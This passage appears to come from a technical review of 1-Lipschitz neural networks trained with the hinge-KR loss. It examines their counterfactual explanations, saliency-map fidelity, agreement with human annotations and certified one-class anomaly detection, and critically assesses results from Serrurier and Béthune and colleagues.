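Let x be a correctly classified positive example and z the negative example that the optimal plan matches with it. Serrurier and colleagues (2022) prove that, as with the KR term alone, ∇f(x), where it exists, has length 1 and points directly away from z, so moving a distance ‖x − z‖ against the gradient leads to z. They also prove that if the optimal classifier makes no errors, the boundary point nearest to x is x − f(x)·∇f(x).

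Both points have the form

x − c·f(x)·∇f(x).

With c = 1 we reach the boundary, and with c = 1 + |f(z)|/|f(x)| we reach z. The same formula works for negative examples because f(x) is then negative, which reverses the direction. In the four-point example with m = 0.75 and α above 1, the points at 0 and 1 score 0.75 and −0.25. Starting from 0, c = 1 leads to the boundary at 0.75 and c = 1.33 leads to the negative point at 1. Using c = 2 overshoots to 1.5.

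Serrurier and colleagues call the altered input a counterfactual explanation, which shows what would have to change for the network to decide differently. An adversarial example also changes the decision, but usually by adding noise that means nothing to a person. A transport route ends at a real example of the other class, though not necessarily the nearest one, because the plan minimises the average distance over all pairs.

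The proof covers only the exact optimum and points where the gradient exists. The gradient may not exist at training examples that have several partners in different directions. The explanation also fails for misclassified examples. A positive example that scores −0.5 has a partner with an even lower score, so its route never crosses the boundary.

Even a perfect optimum might give poor explanations for photographs. Moving in a straight line from one image to another crossfades them, so a path starting at a face without glasses would gradually blend in another person's face. The published images instead change mostly the relevant part of the face. This makes them more useful, but it also suggests that trained networks do not follow the exact transport plan.

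Trained networks also fall short of slope 1. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average gradient length on image datasets rarely exceeds 0.3. To first order, the step c·f(x)·∇f(x) changes the score by c·f(x)·‖∇f(x)‖², so with a gradient length of 0.3, reaching the boundary takes c ≈ 11 instead of 1. This is consistent with the 2022 paper by Serrurier and colleagues, where many of the CelebA counterfactuals use c = 5, 10 or 20.

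### Adding and removing eyeglasses

On the CelebA eyeglasses task, Serrurier and colleagues (2021) attacked each network with DeepFool, which searches for a small change to a face that just moves it across the decision boundary. For the adversarially trained network, the change was barely visible. For the gradient norm preserving networks trained with cross-entropy or the hinge loss, it was more visible but hard to interpret. For the hinge-KR network, the attack added marks around the eyes and at the top of the nose of people without glasses, and tended to erase the glasses of people who wore them. The formula with c = 2 gave similar changes, which Serrurier and colleagues found even more meaningful.

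The networks in this comparison have the same layers and slope constraint but different losses. However, the comparison consists of a few images judged by eye, and the changes to those images differ in size. The hinge-KR network was the most robust to large attacks, so an attack had to alter its images more, and larger changes are easier to see. Scaling all the changes to the same length would show whether their patterns differ.

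The 2022 paper adds more labels and datasets. Its images show mouths opening and closing, moustaches appearing, and cats turning partly into dogs. The gradients for cats concentrate on eye colour and nose size, which suggests the network relies on a few distinguishing features. Serrurier and colleagues acknowledge that the method produces no significant counterfactuals on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

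### Measuring the quality of explanations

The 2022 paper also tests saliency maps, which show the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel. Serrurier and colleagues trained hinge-KR networks on Fashion-MNIST, 22 CelebA labels, a cats-and-dogs dataset and ImageNet. They compared them with ordinary networks of similar size that used ReLU activations, batch normalisation and cross-entropy loss.

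For Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet, they changed the one-against-rest loss so that the wrong classes wouldn't outweigh the true one. The new version gives the wrong classes weights that add up to one, with most of the weight on those with the highest scores. At α = 10 and m = 0.5, this raised accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 72.2% to 88.6%, level with the ordinary network's 88.5%, but reduced robustness. On the other datasets, the hinge-KR networks were less accurate than ordinary ones, scoring 96% against 98% on cats and dogs and 67% against 75% on ImageNet. The hinge-KR networks also took three to six times as long to train.

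μFidelity measures how well an explanation map predicts the effect of hiding pixels. It repeatedly replaces 20% of the image with noise and correlates the total importance of the hidden pixels with the fall in score. A second metric measures instability as one minus the rank correlation between the maps of nearby images. The table gives both metrics for saliency maps.

| Dataset | Fidelity, hinge-KR | Fidelity, ordinary | Instability, hinge-KR | Instability, ordinary |
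|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.156 | −0.001 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| CelebA (moustache) | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Serrurier and colleagues also tried four more elaborate methods: SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, and Grad-CAM. On every dataset, the hinge-KR network's plain saliency map had higher fidelity than any of these four or the plain saliency map achieved on the ordinary network. But the correlations are still low, and the advantage on cats and dogs is tiny.

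Other measures are less favourable. The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the most important pixels first. On this test, the saliency map came last of six methods for both networks on CelebA.

SmoothGrad and saliency maps can't be interchangeable for hinge-KR networks on ImageNet, where SmoothGrad's fidelity is 0.001 and the saliency map's is 0.240. Serrurier and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is unnecessary for these networks because its maps are almost identical to saliency maps, which is plausible on CelebA, where the fidelities are 0.248 and 0.244. Their evidence is the Euclidean distance between the maps, which tends to be small for a 1-Lipschitz network simply because its gradients are small.

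The CelebA results also need some caution. About 4% of the faces have a moustache. The hinge-KR network detects 86% of them but also reports a moustache on 24% of the other faces, so only about 13% of its positive predictions are right, compared with about two thirds for the ordinary network. A map can describe a network's score faithfully even when the prediction is wrong, so high fidelity doesn't mean the network has learned what a moustache looks like.

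Serrurier and colleagues compared each network's saliency maps with the ClickMe dataset, in which people marked the parts of ImageNet images that matter for recognising the object. They computed the rank correlation between the maps and these marks, then divided it by the agreement among the people.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge-KR ResNet-50, larger version | 70.0% | 0.57 |
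| Hinge-KR ResNet-50 | 67.0% | 0.54 |
| ResNet-50 trained to match human marks | 77.0% | 0.44 |
| VGG16 | 71.3% | 0.35 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 74.8% | 0.33 |
| Swin transformer | 85.2% | 0.03 |

The hinge-KR networks agreed with people more than any of the over 100 other networks, including one trained to do so. Their lower accuracy doesn't explain this, since VGG16 is about as accurate as the larger hinge-KR network but agrees with people far less.

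### Is it the loss or the Lipschitz constraint?

We can't tell from these measurements how much of the improvement comes from the hinge-KR loss, because the hinge-KR networks also differ from the ordinary ones in their slope constraint, activations and normalisation. None of the measured comparisons includes a 1-Lipschitz network trained with cross-entropy or the hinge loss alone.

There is some evidence that the constraint matters by itself. Serrurier and colleagues cite earlier work by Fel and colleagues, who found better explanation scores for 1-Lipschitz networks trained without this loss. Another clue comes from BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image contains a digit and an uninformative block. A good saliency map should not highlight the block. Among the 20% of pixels ranked highest by the map, 47.5% were inside the block for an ordinary network, 16.7% for an adversarially trained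 one and 16.8% for a hinge-KR network. Among the top 30%, the adversarially trained network did slightly better, with 29.9% inside the block compared with 32.9% for the hinge-KR network. So robust training without a transport loss can improve the gradients just as much, at least on this simple task. The comparison is rough, because the results for the ordinary and adversarially trained networks come from a different paper.

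On ImageNet, by contrast, adversarial training didn't improve agreement with people at all. But the network lost only 1.2 points of accuracy, which suggests that its adversarial training was mild.

In theory, the choice of loss should make some difference. The hinge loss alone also corresponds to a transport problem, derived by giving each example a weight between 0 and 1, as for the hinge-KR loss. Examples past the margin get zero weight, so no route passes through them and nothing determines their gradients. Examples inside the margin still send or receive mass, and their gradients point along the routes. Adding the KR term extends this property to every example, because each must then send or receive at least its original mass. The advantage of hinge-KR should therefore be largest for examples well past the margin and shrink as the hinge margin grows. One could test this directly by training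 the same 1-Lipschitz network with each loss, tuning both versions to similar accuracy, and comparing their saliency maps at different prediction margins.

### Detecting anomalies from normal examples

One-class classification means training a model on normal examples alone to recognise anomalies, such as fraudulent payments or industrial defects. Béthune and colleagues score each input by its signed distance to the edge of the region that normal data occupy, with positive scores inside. The hinge-KR loss requires two classes, so their method generates the negative examples during training.

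It first draws random points from a box that contains all plausible inputs. For images, this box includes every combination of pixel values, so nearly all the points look like noise. The method then moves each point z towards the current boundary in T small steps:

z ← z − (η/T)·(f(z) + ε)·∇f(z)/‖∇f(z)‖²

The target is the level where the score is −ε, with ε equal to the margin m. Dividing by the squared gradient length compensates for slopes below 1. The method picks η at random between 0 and 1 for each point, to spread the points between their starting positions and the target. The network trains for a few updates with the normal examples labelled +1 and the generated ones −1, then generates a new batch and repeats.

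The steps as printed don't reach their target. Where the score is linear, each step closes a fraction η/T of the remaining gap, so even with η = 1, about a third of the gap is left after the last step, whether T is 4 or 32. The generated examples may therefore stay further from the normal data than intended.

Béthune and colleagues prove that if the generated examples fill the box except for a gap of 2m around the normal data, the best 1-Lipschitz function equals the signed distance plus m. They state this for any positive hinge weight, but their proof relies on the earlier claim that separated classes always give zero hinge loss, which is false when the weight is small. This probably matters little in their experiments, where the weight in the per-example form is between 100 and 1,000.

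Normal images fill almost none of the space of possible images, so their region has practically no interior. The exact signed distance would therefore be close to zero for every normal image. For any other image, it would be the negative of the distance to the nearest normal image. For this reason, Béthune and colleagues describe the method as a form of nearest-neighbour search that uses a network instead of stored examples.

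### What the anomaly score certifies

As in two-class problems, the size of the score is a certified radius. The usual measure of performance is the AUROC, the probability that a random normal example scores higher than a random anomaly, with 50% for guessing. An attack of size ε can lower the normal example's score by ε and raise the anomaly's by ε. The certified AUROC is therefore the probability that the normal example scores higher by more than 2ε. (The published formula shifts the scores in the opposite direction, which would make the AUROC rise under attack. The reported values fall, as they should.)

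Béthune and colleagues trained one network for each class of MNIST and CIFAR-10, treating all other classes as anomalies. The table gives average AUROCs. Deep SVDD is a neural method that maps normal examples close together, and Isolation Forest measures how quickly random splits separate an input from the rest. The attack results for the hinge-KR method come from a single run.

| Method | Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
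|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge-KR | No attack | 95.5% | 57.4% |
| Hinge-KR | Certified at 16/255 | 89.9% | 48.8% |
| Hinge-KR | Certified at 36/255 | 78.4% | 38.4% |
| Hinge-KR | PGD at 36/255 | 91.8% | 56.7% |
| Deep SVDD | No attack | 94.8% | 64.8% |
| Deep SVDD | PGD at 36/255 | 88.2% | 28.4% |
| Isolation Forest | No attack | 92.3% | 55.4% |

On MNIST, the hinge-KR method matches Deep SVDD and adds a useful certificate. On CIFAR-10, it is hardly better than guessing even without an attack, so its resistance to attacks is of little use. We would expect gradients far below length 1 to produce the wide gaps between the certified and attacked results.

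The certificates may also need a correction, because the networks use deel-lip's convolutions. If these apply the average-based factor described earlier, the MNIST network's Lipschitz constant could be as high as 1.7. The result for 36/255 would then be guaranteed only up to about 21/255.

On tabular data, such as medical records, the method had an average rank of 7.1 among 15 methods, while Isolation Forest had the best average rank, 4.5. The method's rank slightly overstates its performance, because Béthune and colleagues tried four margins on each dataset and reported the best result.

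The method failed on the cats-and-dogs dataset. Trained on cats alone, it distinguished them from dogs with an AUROC of barely 55%, whereas the two-class hinge-KR network of Serrurier and colleagues reached 96% accuracy on a similar dataset. Béthune and colleagues attribute the failure to Euclidean distance, which is a poor measure of similarity between photographs. The negative examples probably contribute too, because a network can learn to tell cats from altered noise without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs.

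Continuing the generating steps towards the average score of normal examples turns noise into images that the network classifies as normal. With MNIST, some of these images show digits from classes absent from training, so the region that the network classifies as normal also contains anomalies.
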